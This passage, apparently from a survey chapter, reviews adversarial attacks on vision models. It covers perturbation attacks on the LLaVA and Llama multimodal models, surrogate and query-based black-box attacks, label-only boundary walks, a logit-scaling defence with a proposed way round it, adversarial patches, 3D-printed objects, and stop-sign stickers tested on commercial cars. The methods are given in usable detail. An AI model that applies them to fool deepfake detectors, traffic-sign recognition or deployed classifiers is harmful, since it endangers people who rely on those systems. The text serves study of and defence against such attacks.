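The images lower both models' accuracy, even with changes of 2 levels. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust because its accuracy never fell by more than 10.4 percentage points, while LLaVA's fell by up to 36. This conclusion is doubtful because Llama started at only 42.8% and so had fewer correct answers to lose. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on the full data set, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own set-up, such as the format of the prompt. As a share of its original accuracy, Llama lost 15% at a budget of 2/255 and 23% at 8/255,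 compared with 8% and 10% for LLaVA. LLaVA lost the larger share only at the two largest budgets.

Budgets that large would let the attacker turn every photograph a uniform grey, so these tests reveal little about robustness to subtle changes. LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly when the attack could replace the image completely. Some questions, particularly yes-or-no ones, can be answered by guessing, and the lenient matching rule makes a guess more likely to count as correct. Without a score for blank images, one can't tell how much of the 51.4% comes from guessing and how much from the attack failing to mislead the model.

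Llama's results point more clearly to a weak attack. Its accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. Every perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so the best attack at 128/255 must do at least as well as the best attack at 4/255. Sampling error, which Fox and colleagues put at 3 to 4 points, may explain part of the rise. The attack's objective may also have contributed, because it made the model's current output less likely without targeting a particular wrong answer, and a reworded answer can still be correct.

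Fox and colleagues also review attacks that had much larger effects with smaller changes. Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein reported in 2023 that changes of a single level were enough to control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another open model. Luke Bailey and colleagues used targeted PGD on an earlier LLaVA model, with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255, and succeeded more than 80% of the time at tasks such as making it output an exact message of their choice. The models and tasks differ, but these results suggest that the 7-point loss at 2/255 reflects a limit of the attack used more than robustness in LLaVA.

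## Attacks without access to the model's gradients

The attacks in the previous section need the target classifier's gradient, but companies that sell access to a classifier over the internet normally keep its weights private. An attacker without the weights can still use the gradient of a different model to make an image that may also fool the target, or submit images to the target and learn from its outputs.

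### What the attacker knows

"White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe these attackers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", sort what an attacker may know into information about the model, its data, its training and any defence. For the model itself they distinguish these grades:

- the weights
- the architecture, either exactly or as a list of candidates
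- the scores (logits or probabilities) for any image the attacker submits
- the predicted label only

One kind of knowledge about a model ranks above another if the attacker can compute the second from the first. An attacker with the weights can run the model to get its scores, and can read the label from the scores. Some attackers know nothing about the model except its possible architectures, so they must develop the image on a similar model and submit the finished version once. Access to data can also be ranked, from the training images, to other images from the same source, to only unrelated images.

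*SoK*, a second survey of this type, by Suya, Suri and colleagues, covers 164 black-box attacks and subdivides the "scores" category. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely labels. Google's Cloud Vision, for example, uses tens of thousands of labels, and few customers would want a score for each. Only one of the 164 attacks was explicitly designed for this case.

Researchers usually test defences against white-box attackers, who have the model's weights. These attackers can also run every attack that doesn't require the weights, so a classifier that resists every white-box attacker also resists attackers without the weights. A defence that depends on keeping the weights secret also fails once they leak or an attacker trains a close enough copy of the model.

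One objection to such tests is that they overstate what most attackers can do. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that real attackers see labels more often than probabilities. Suya and colleagues cite an analysis by Apruzzese and colleagues, which found that real attackers prefer cheap methods they can automate.

### Training or borrowing a surrogate

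Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only labels and has no large training set. The attacker trains a surrogate model as follows:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture suited to images. Its exact layers make little difference.
3. Submit the images to the target and train the surrogate on the labels that come back.
4. For each image, compute the surrogate's gradient for the class the target named, and add a small multiple of the gradient's sign to make a new image.
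5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 3.

The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them are the most useful for locating its decision boundaries. Random-noise queries had failed to produce a useful surrogate. The set doubles in each round, so 100 initial digits grow to 6,400 images after six rounds, each requiring one query to the target.

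The attacker then runs an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84% of the resulting images. Models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96% and 89%, although the surrogates in those tests were only logistic regressions. The attack also worked against defences that had made adversarial examples harder to compute, because the surrogate had no such defence.

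The services had trained all these models for the researchers' own accounts, on small image sets. Suya and colleagues say that copying a model this way fails on complex image tasks. For photographs, attackers usually use a network that somebody else has trained.

An attacker can sometimes succeed using only a public component of the system. Some detectors of AI-generated images pass a picture through an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses and restores it, and classify the picture as generated if the restoration error is small. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) used PGD on public autoencoders to increase that error, with budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. They did not use any detector in the attack, yet the same altered images made all three detectors they tested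 much worse at telling generated pictures from real ones. They argue that "white-box" and "black-box" hardly apply here, since whoever generated the picture already has the autoencoder.

### Why the chosen label often fails to transfer

Szegedy and colleagues' first transfer tests used small digit classifiers and counted any wrong label as a success. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested on ImageNet whether the target label also transferred. They took 100 photographs that five networks all labelled correctly, and for each chose a target class very different in meaning from the true one.

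Untargeted examples made on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. However, the perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels, whereas a budget of 4/255 allows at most 4. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2 levels, the images still fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly. Images made on one ResNet did not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than to a different type of network.

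Targeted examples made on a single network almost never made another network predict the target label. This may be because the networks' gradients were orthogonal to one another, as Liu and colleagues report, even though their decision boundaries aligned well. A large perturbation can leave the true class's region in many directions, so an untargeted attack can succeed even when the networks differ somewhat. A targeted attack has to end in one region out of 1,000, and the direction that leads there on the surrogate is a poor predictor of the direction needed on the network under attack.

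Their remedy was to attack several networks together. The survey *Adversarial Examples* gives the problem in this form:

minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t | x') ) + λ‖x' − x‖

Here pᵢ(t | x') is the probability that network i gives the target class, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. The first term approaches zero only when every network gives the target a probability close to 1. If three of four equally weighted networks give the target a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the first term is still 0.29. A perturbation that works on all four networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them.

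This method was the first to produce targeted ImageNet examples that kept their target label on another network in a large share of cases. Some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose training data was unknown and whose labels were very different from ImageNet's. Liu and colleagues did not query the service to build a surrogate model.

Targeted transfer was difficult partly because attackers stopped too early. Suya and colleagues ran attacks on a DenseNet-201 classifier for 30 minutes per batch of images, instead of the customary limit of about 40 iterations. The targeted success rate of one attack, which combines momentum with random changes to the input, rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. The images had fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped then would have lost most of the benefit. But longer runs don't always help. Against an adversarially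 trained network, the success rate of an untargeted attack peaked after about ten iterations.

### How well attacks transfer to defended models

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the usual budget of 4/255. All were untargeted. LGV attacks variants of one surrogate and makes no queries. BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries, while Square Attack uses queries alone. These are the success rates against an undefended ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Swin-L, a much larger network with a stronger form of adversarial training:

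| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

The white-box AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images against the defended ResNet-50 and 26.0% against Swin-L. Against Swin-L, an attacker with ordinary surrogate models succeeded about one-twentieth as often as an attacker with the model's weights, which gives some support to the objection to white-box testing.

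But the surrogates in the table had standard training. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained ones, BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against Swin-L, and the transfer attack GHOST rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. The same change weakened attacks on the undefended network, where BASES fell from 81% to 18%. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the target was trained, even without its weights, and a low transfer rate may reflect a poor choice of surrogate.

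Models that did better against AutoAttack mostly did better against black-box attacks too, which supports using white-box tests as a guide to black-box robustness. One clear exception was a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It came second on the AutoAttack leaderboard, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models trained with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this happens because the ordinary network resembles the surrogate models attackers use.

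### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who receives scores can measure how they change. Let J(x) be a quantity the attacker wants to lower, such as the score of the true class minus the highest other score. Dashtbani and colleagues give the usual estimate of its gradient:

ĝ = ( J(x + μu) − J(x) ) / μ · u

Here u is a random direction, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution, and μ is a small step. The fraction is the slope of J along u, and multiplying it by u gives a vector. The average of this estimate over many random directions approaches the gradient.

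For example, suppose the true gradient for two pixels is (3, 1) and, for simplicity, every entry of u is 1 or −1. The slope along (1, 1) is 4, which gives the estimate (4, 4). The slope along (1, −1) is 2, which gives (2, −2). Both estimates are poor, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 1).

Each direction takes one query, and J(x) itself takes one more. Estimating one gradient by measuring every value of a 224 × 224 colour image separately would take 150,529 queries. The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack used 60 random samples per step in Dashtbani and colleagues' ImageNet tests. With so few directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(60/150,528), or 0.02. The attack still makes progress because the part of the step that points the wrong way mostly has little effect on J.

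The Bandit attack needs fewer queries to estimate the gradient because it assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little from one step to the next.

### Random search

Square Attack proposes a random change, submits the changed image, and keeps the change if J falls, without estimating a gradient. Each proposal alters a square patch of pixels, which initially covers 5% of the image in Dashtbani and colleagues' settings, or about 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. A proposal takes one query, and the attack needs to know only whether J fell.

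Dashtbani and colleagues ran five score-based attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and at most 10,000 queries per image. The averages include successful attacks only:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 74 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 314 |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 428 |
| NES | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 1,615 |

At 60 queries per step, NES needed about 23 steps. The budget was 12.75/255, three times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, so these counts are probably lower than an attacker would need at the usual budget. Dashtbani and colleagues do not say whether the attacks were targeted, but they describe random search as lowering the score of the correct class, which is an untargeted attack.

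Suya and colleagues also report that untargeted attacks often need fewer than 100 queries when the attacker can see all the class scores. Targeted attacks need more, but with all the scores they still almost always succeed within 10,000 queries. Gradient estimation tends to work better for finding the smallest possible perturbation, while random search tends to work better when the attacker has a fixed budget, particularly in ℓ∞.

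### Walking along the boundary

If the service returns only a label, a small change to the image usually leaves that label unchanged, so the label is informative only near a decision boundary. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier gives a different label from the clean image, and move it closer to the clean image while keeping the labels different. The starting image can look nothing like the clean one. For a targeted attack, it can be any photograph that the classifier assigns to the target class.

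In the three-class example, the clean input is (1, 0.6), in class 1, and the attacker starts from (0, 1), which the classifier assigns to class 2. The attacker tests the midpoint between them, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change of label, and so on. Ten queries locate where the line between the two points crosses the boundary, to within a thousandth of the distance between them. The crossing is at (0.714, 0.714), which is 0.308 from the clean input. The nearest point on the boundary, (0.8, 0.8), is 0.283 from the clean input.

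The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published in 2018, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the clean image by a random walk. Each iteration takes a random step that keeps roughly the same distance from the clean image, then a small step closer to it. The attack keeps the new image only if the model still misclassifies it.

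HopSkipJump, published in 2020 by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, uses labels to estimate a direction roughly at right angles to the boundary. It adds many small random perturbations to an image at the boundary and gets the model's label for each result. It then averages the perturbations, reversing the sign of those that don't give a wrong label, to obtain the direction. In the example, this direction lowers the first value and raises the second by equal amounts. A step of 0.2 in each value leads to (0.514, 0.914). Halving the distance from there to the clean input reaches the boundary again at (0.757, 0.757), which is 0.289 from the clean input. Repeating the procedure brings the image closer still.

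Label-only attacks need many more queries than attacks that use scores. Dashtbani and colleagues put the difference at thousands of queries for label-only attacks against dozens for score-based ones. In Suya and colleagues' targeted tests, the best label-only attack succeeded on just 20% of images within 10,000 queries. Stopping an attack early still leaves an adversarial image, but it may look like a mixture of the clean photograph and the starting image.

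Suya and colleagues also adapted Square Attack to a service that returns the top label with its confidence. SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label, beat the adapted attack over most of the range up to 100,000 queries. An attacker can always ignore the confidence score, so this result reflects how well developed the attacks for that setting are more than how useful the score is.

### Why published success rates are hard to compare

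Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled published results on undefended ImageNet classifiers by what the attacker knew. All the attacks were untargeted.

| What the attacker has | Attack | Average success | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar models and the training data | BIA | 93.5% | ℓ∞, 10/256 |
| similar models and the training data | ATA | 79.7% | ℓ0, 1,024 pixels |
| similar models and the training data | LGV | 72.4% | ℓ∞, size not stated |
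| labels | MASSA | 99.5% | ℓ2 |
| scores | Pixle | 98.5% | ℓ0 |
| weights | LGV, white-box version | 97.1% | ℓ∞ |

An attacker with the model's weights can compute its labels, so access to the weights is at least as useful as access to the labels. The differences in the table must therefore come from the norms, the budgets, the models attacked and the quality of the algorithms, rather than from how much the attacker knows.

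The percentages also include images that the classifiers got wrong without an attack. On the Inception-v3 network, LGV had a success rate of 45.4%, but the clean error rate, measured without an attack, was 23.8%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose subtracting the square of the clean error rate from the square of the success rate. This gives LGV a score of 0.15 on Inception-v3, while BIA averages 0.81.

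They conclude from the high transfer rates that transfer attacks may be easier than people had thought, but add that none of the transfer attacks they compared had been tested on defended models. Djilani and colleagues' results suggest that the conclusion does not hold for defended models, at least with ordinary surrogates.

Suya and colleagues found that an unstated difference in what attackers know could also make the wrong attack look better. The ODS-RGF attack used an ensemble of four surrogates to choose its query directions, and its designers compared it with Square Attack, which used none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, and Square Attack needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could, by first trying to transfer images made on the surrogates and running Square Attack only on those that failed. This took 117 queries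 on average and succeeded on every image, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

### Distorting the scores

Because scores save an attacker many queries, a defender can try to make them misleading without changing the label. A 2022 defence called AAA reshapes the returned logits so that the attacker's loss follows a sine-like curve. On parts of this curve, an image moving closer to the boundary appears to be moving away from it. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier, AAA cut the success rate of Square Attack from 100% to 45.8%. They also designed an adaptive attack that reverses its search direction after ten failed attempts in a row. This attack succeeded 81.4% of the time, using an average of 2,946 queries.

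They argue that AAA is weak because it is predictable. Their own defence, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for each query, drawn from a range such as 0.5 to 1,000. The factor is always positive, so the order of the classes and the accuracy stay the same. However, the confidence scores become less reliable, which matters to users who act on them.

The factor disrupts random search because the attacker can no longer tell whether a change helped. Suppose a proposal lowers the true margin between two logits from 2 to 1.8, but the factor is 1 before the change and 3 after it. The attacker sees the margin rise from 2 to 5.4 and rejects a useful step. With the wide range of factors, the success rate on the ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 48.5% for Square Attack, from 99.3% to 56.9% for NES, and from 100% to 21.4% for SignHunter. At twice the perturbation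 budget, Square Attack still succeeded on 86.9% of images.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested their defence against an adaptive attack that submits each image several times and averages the outputs to cancel the randomness. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with the wide range, Square Attack succeeded 36% of the time without averaging, 43% with 10 queries per step and 73% with 100. The successful attacks with 100 queries per step took about 2,000 queries on average. This is roughly 18 times as many as on the undefended classifier, but well within the paper's limit of 10,000.

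Averaging is also a poor way to remove a factor that multiplies every logit equally, because a ratio of gaps between logits removes it completely. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the gap between the two highest is half the gap between the highest and the lowest, and multiplying all three by 10 or by 0.6 doesn't change that. An attacker could try to lower this ratio, which reaches zero at the boundary between the top two classes, and would need only one query per proposal. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, so their threat model allows this. They report no test of it, and it is unclear whether the ratio would guide the search as well as the true margin does. Until someone tests it, the 73% is a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

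The defence never changes a label, so every adversarial example is still misclassified. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop label-only attacks. It does not affect transfer attacks like LGV either, since they never use the target model's scores.

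## Patches, physical objects and the dispute over small budgets

Most attacks described so far keep the perturbation δ within a small budget ε, such as 8/255 per pixel value. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that this limit has little to do with how anyone would attack a real system. Ian Goodfellow, who introduced the fast gradient sign method, is one of the five authors, but the paper includes his objections to parts of the argument.

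### The case against small budgets

The argument starts from a broad definition. An adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a clean image. What attackers can submit then depends on what they are trying to do, and Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations:

- The altered image must be indistinguishable from a clean image that the attacker did not choose. They found no real system that attackers could only fool this way.
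- The attacker may alter a given image in any way that preserves its content. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film it off a television, because the viewers will put up with that.
- The attacker may submit anything that looks unsuspicious. People on a building's blacklist can wear any disguise that the guards take for a real, uncovered face.
- The input must carry some content, but the attacker can build it from scratch. Spam and malicious software are the usual examples.
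- The attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

Research on small budgets comes closest to the first situation. A subtle change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who fails with one can try a bigger change or start from another image.

The next premise is that attackers usually have easier options. Papers on defences often mention a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Someone who wants the car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can coat the licence plate with a spray intended to overexpose it in photographs. An adversarial plate would fool only the software, and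 a person may review the picture.

Even if attackers had to be subtle, a norm budget would rule out some changes that hardly anyone notices, such as shifting a photograph by one pixel. Wherever a black pixel borders a white one, the shift changes a value by 255 levels, far beyond an ℓ∞ budget of 8.

An attacker who can choose the image may not need to alter it. The attacker can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. At an error rate of 5%, this takes 20 tries on average. Many defences raise the error rate on clean images, and if a defence raised it to 10%, the attacker would need only 10 tries on average.

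They illustrate the gap with the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up well against attacks within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their attack changed only background pixels, those more than two steps away from any bright part of the digit, but could change them by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to zero, although the digits remained readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries.

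From all this they conclude that greater robustness has no clear relationship to security unless one knows what the attacker can do.

### The norm ball as a minimum test

The main reply is that a small budget was never meant to describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped solutions would carry over to harder problems. Researchers can reuse the clean image's label for any image within the budget, but nobody has a comparable way to label the rest of the input space automatically.

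Robustness within a small budget is also a minimum requirement. An attacker who only has to preserve an image's content can still choose to make small changes, so a classifier that fails within 8/255 also fails against that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, since they define indistinguishable changes as content-preserving.

Goodfellow's own objection concerns the test set attack. He thinks that what matters for security is how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it on other models, and that the number of errors is usually irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces a single point for each image, which is a vanishing share of all possible images, but the attacker knows exactly where to look. He suggests deciding how much clean accuracy to give up by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, the overall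 error rate is

(1 − q) × clean error + q × error under attack

If a defence raises the clean error by 4 percentage points and lowers the error under attack by 40, it is worth having when q exceeds 4/(4 + 40), or about 9%. The paper gives a threshold of 7.1% for adversarial logit pairing. That number came from a 10-step attack, and Engstrom and colleagues later broke a published version of the defence almost completely, so the true threshold may be much higher.

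The reply shows that small-budget robustness is necessary against an attacker who can find the perturbations. It does not show that such robustness is close to sufficient, and the background attack on MNIST is good evidence that it isn't. By 2018, solutions had not carried over as hoped either. The best defences trained directly on the norm used to test them, and Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that they did not generalise to other kinds of change. Evaluation had also proved harder than intended, since later attacks had overturned the reported robustness of 18 defences.

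The premise that attackers have easier options is convincing for road signs but weaker for digital files. Someone who wants an AI-generated picture to pass as real has a reason to keep its quality high, and the small perturbations that Demchenko and colleagues used against detectors largely preserve it. This attacker doesn't strictly need to be subtle, because viewers never see the unaltered picture. But attackers may choose small perturbations even when they don't have to, which is enough to make robustness to them useful.

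### Rotations and shifts

Rotating or shifting an image usually preserves its content but changes the pixels by more than any small norm budget allows. The attacker chooses only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. If the limits are 30 degrees and 3 pixels in either direction, trying every second degree and every whole-pixel shift takes 31 × 7 × 7 = 1,519 queries and no gradients. A defender can run the same search and get a fairly reliable result, because it misses only the small gaps between the tested values, whereas nobody can search all perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget.

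Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Logan Engstrom and others showing that random transformations are an effective way to find errors. They also cite Rosenfeld's finding that moving one object around in the background of a scene can make a detector miss or mislabel other objects. Training on one family of transformations can protect a classifier against that family, so they suggest leaving some families out of training and testing on those to roughly simulate an attacker whose method the defender did not foresee.

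### One object, many views

An attacker can't control the angle from which a physical object is photographed. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed adversarial images could fool a classifier through a phone camera, but their software used printed markers to straighten and crop each photograph before classification, so the view hardly varied. In later tests, ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working after a small change of angle.

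Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the changes of view in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the altered image x' that does best on average over random transformations r:

maximise E[ log p(t | r(x')) − λ ‖LAB(r(x')) − LAB(r(x))‖₂ ]

E is the average over r, and p(t | r(x')) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class t after the transformation. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The second term therefore penalises visible changes, measured in the transformed image that the classifier receives, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the attack draws random transformations, averages their gradients and updates x'.

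A small example shows what the averaging does. Suppose an attacker can change two colour values by amounts a and b, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The changes raise the target's score by 3a − b when seen from the left and by 3b − a when seen from the right. The best choice for the left view alone is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the score by 0.4 from the left but lowers it by 0.4 from the right. EOT maximises the average, a + b, with (0.1, 0.1), which raises the score by 0.2 from both sides. To gain 0.4 from both, the attacker would need changes twice as large. Athalye and colleagues likewise report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

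For solid objects, x' is the pattern of colours on the surface, and r includes rendering the object from a random angle. For any fixed angle and lighting, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The attack also simulated camera noise, changes in brightness and colour errors from 3D printing.

Athalye and colleagues printed an adversarial turtle and an adversarial baseball, each with a randomly chosen target class, and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down. They used Inception-v3, an ordinary ImageNet classifier whose weights they had. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

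| Object | Target class | Labelled as target | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target. The turtle's most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", and the baseball was often classified as "coffee" or "bakery".

Two objects are a small sample, but Athalye and colleagues also tested 200 object-target combinations in simulation, where the classifier gave the target class in 83.4% of views on average. This is strong evidence that a change of angle alone does not protect an undefended classifier. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, while a road sign may appear several times larger as a car approaches it.

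### A patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used the same idea to make a sticker that works in scenes the attacker has never seen. They put no limit on how much the pixels under the sticker change, but the rest of the image stays as it is. The objective is to maximise

E[ log p(t | A(P, x, l, r)) ]

where A(P, x, l, r) is the image x after the attacker has transformed the patch P by r and pasted it at location l. The average now runs over training images and locations as well as transformations, so the patch can't rely on any particular background. The attacker optimises it with gradient steps, as in other white-box attacks.

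"Adversarial Patch" is best known for a demonstration in which the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After a printed patch was placed on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch had been trained on five ImageNet networks, including VGG16. In another test, a patch was trained on four of the networks and tried on the fifth.

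A picture with a toaster-like sticker in it arguably does show a toaster. To control for this, Brown and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which worked much less well than the patch at the same size. They believe the attack works because a classifier that has to give each image a single label learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object. If so, a detector that labels each object separately should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana.

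The patch worked less well on a phone app whose model the researchers had not used. It transferred to some extent, but only when it took up a large part of the picture. One reason may be that they had not adjusted its colours for printing. The patch also does not work at every angle, and they advise keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

Brown and colleagues conclude that defending only against small perturbations is not enough, because many systems run without anyone checking each image, and a person who does see the patch may take it for art. Gilmer, who worked on both papers, reaches a similar conclusion in the other.

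### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Their attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t) ]

The average runs over pictures xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulated transformations can miss physical effects, and others are synthetic variations. Tᵢ moves and rotates the perturbation to match the sign in each picture. The mask M is zero except where the stickers go. To place the mask, the attack first finds a sparse perturbation over the whole sign, which reveals the most vulnerable areas, then recomputes the perturbation within sticker shapes that resemble graffiti. For each sticker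 colour, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together the differences between that colour and every colour the printer can produce, then adds up these products. The score is zero if the printer can match every sticker colour exactly.

They tested the attack on two sign classifiers of their own, with full access to the weights. LISA-CNN was 91% accurate on its test set, and GTSRB-CNN was 95.7% accurate. In the stationary tests they photographed the sign from set distances and angles, and in the drive-by tests they filmed it from a car heading towards it.

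| Attack | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These are high rates for a targeted attack on a real object outdoors. But both classifiers received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car's software has to find the sign in the whole scene first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, using data from the sticker experiment. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper. They later extended RP2 to YOLO, a widely used detector.

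### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on cars that people can buy. These attacks succeed if the car fails to show the sign to the driver, so the results bear only indirectly on targeted misclassification.

They chose the three published attacks that had hidden signs from models other than the one the attacker used: the detector version of RP2 and the later attacks SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. They used two surrogate detectors to design the stickers, then tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one did both), which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. They tested each combination three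 times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

Only two of the 30 combinations ever worked. Both succeeded in all three runs, on the stop-sign function of the same car. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. FTE, which had earlier fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars.

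Part of the explanation is that most of these cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. With five such moments and a 50% chance of success at each, the attack hides the sign 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, which happens 97% of the time.

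Research papers usually report an average over video frames or distances, which conceals this difference. Wang and colleagues measured the three hiding attacks outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, on detectors whose weights the attacker had, and estimated how often each would succeed against a system with this kind of memory:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Success in the worst 5-metre stretch | Estimated success with memory |
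|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

On six detectors that the attacker had no access to, SIB's success rate averaged 38.9% per frame, less than half its rate with access to the model. The estimate with memory was 12.4%, about two-thirds lower still. Estimates with memory multiply the success rates at successive moments as if they were independent. Stickers that hide a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the real figures may be higher.

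Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that was fooled did remember them. Wang and colleagues present memory as one likely factor but do not settle what the others are, since the manufacturers keep their software private. The low test speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and 2 seconds at 30 mph, so the test cars had far more chances to detect the sign than they would have had in traffic.

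The effect of memory on a targeted attack depends on which reading of the sign the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the stickers have to work from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, only the last few metres matter for a speed-limit sign. In either case, a success rate of 84.8% of frames, as in the sticker experiment, isn't enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on where the other 15.2% occur.

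*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) offers some contrary evidence on misclassification. It reports that altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the recognition system's model, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues found that the same attack can succeed every time on one car and never on another, so results from one system may not generalise. They estimate that their own findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four.

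Simulated stickers avoid the expense of road tests, but they leave out printing errors and camera noise. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) simulated stickers covering about 5% of the image and treats its robust accuracy as a lower bound because of these omissions. The bound applies only to the attacks the paper tested, since a better attack could lower the figure.

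### A wrapped car and a surveillance camera

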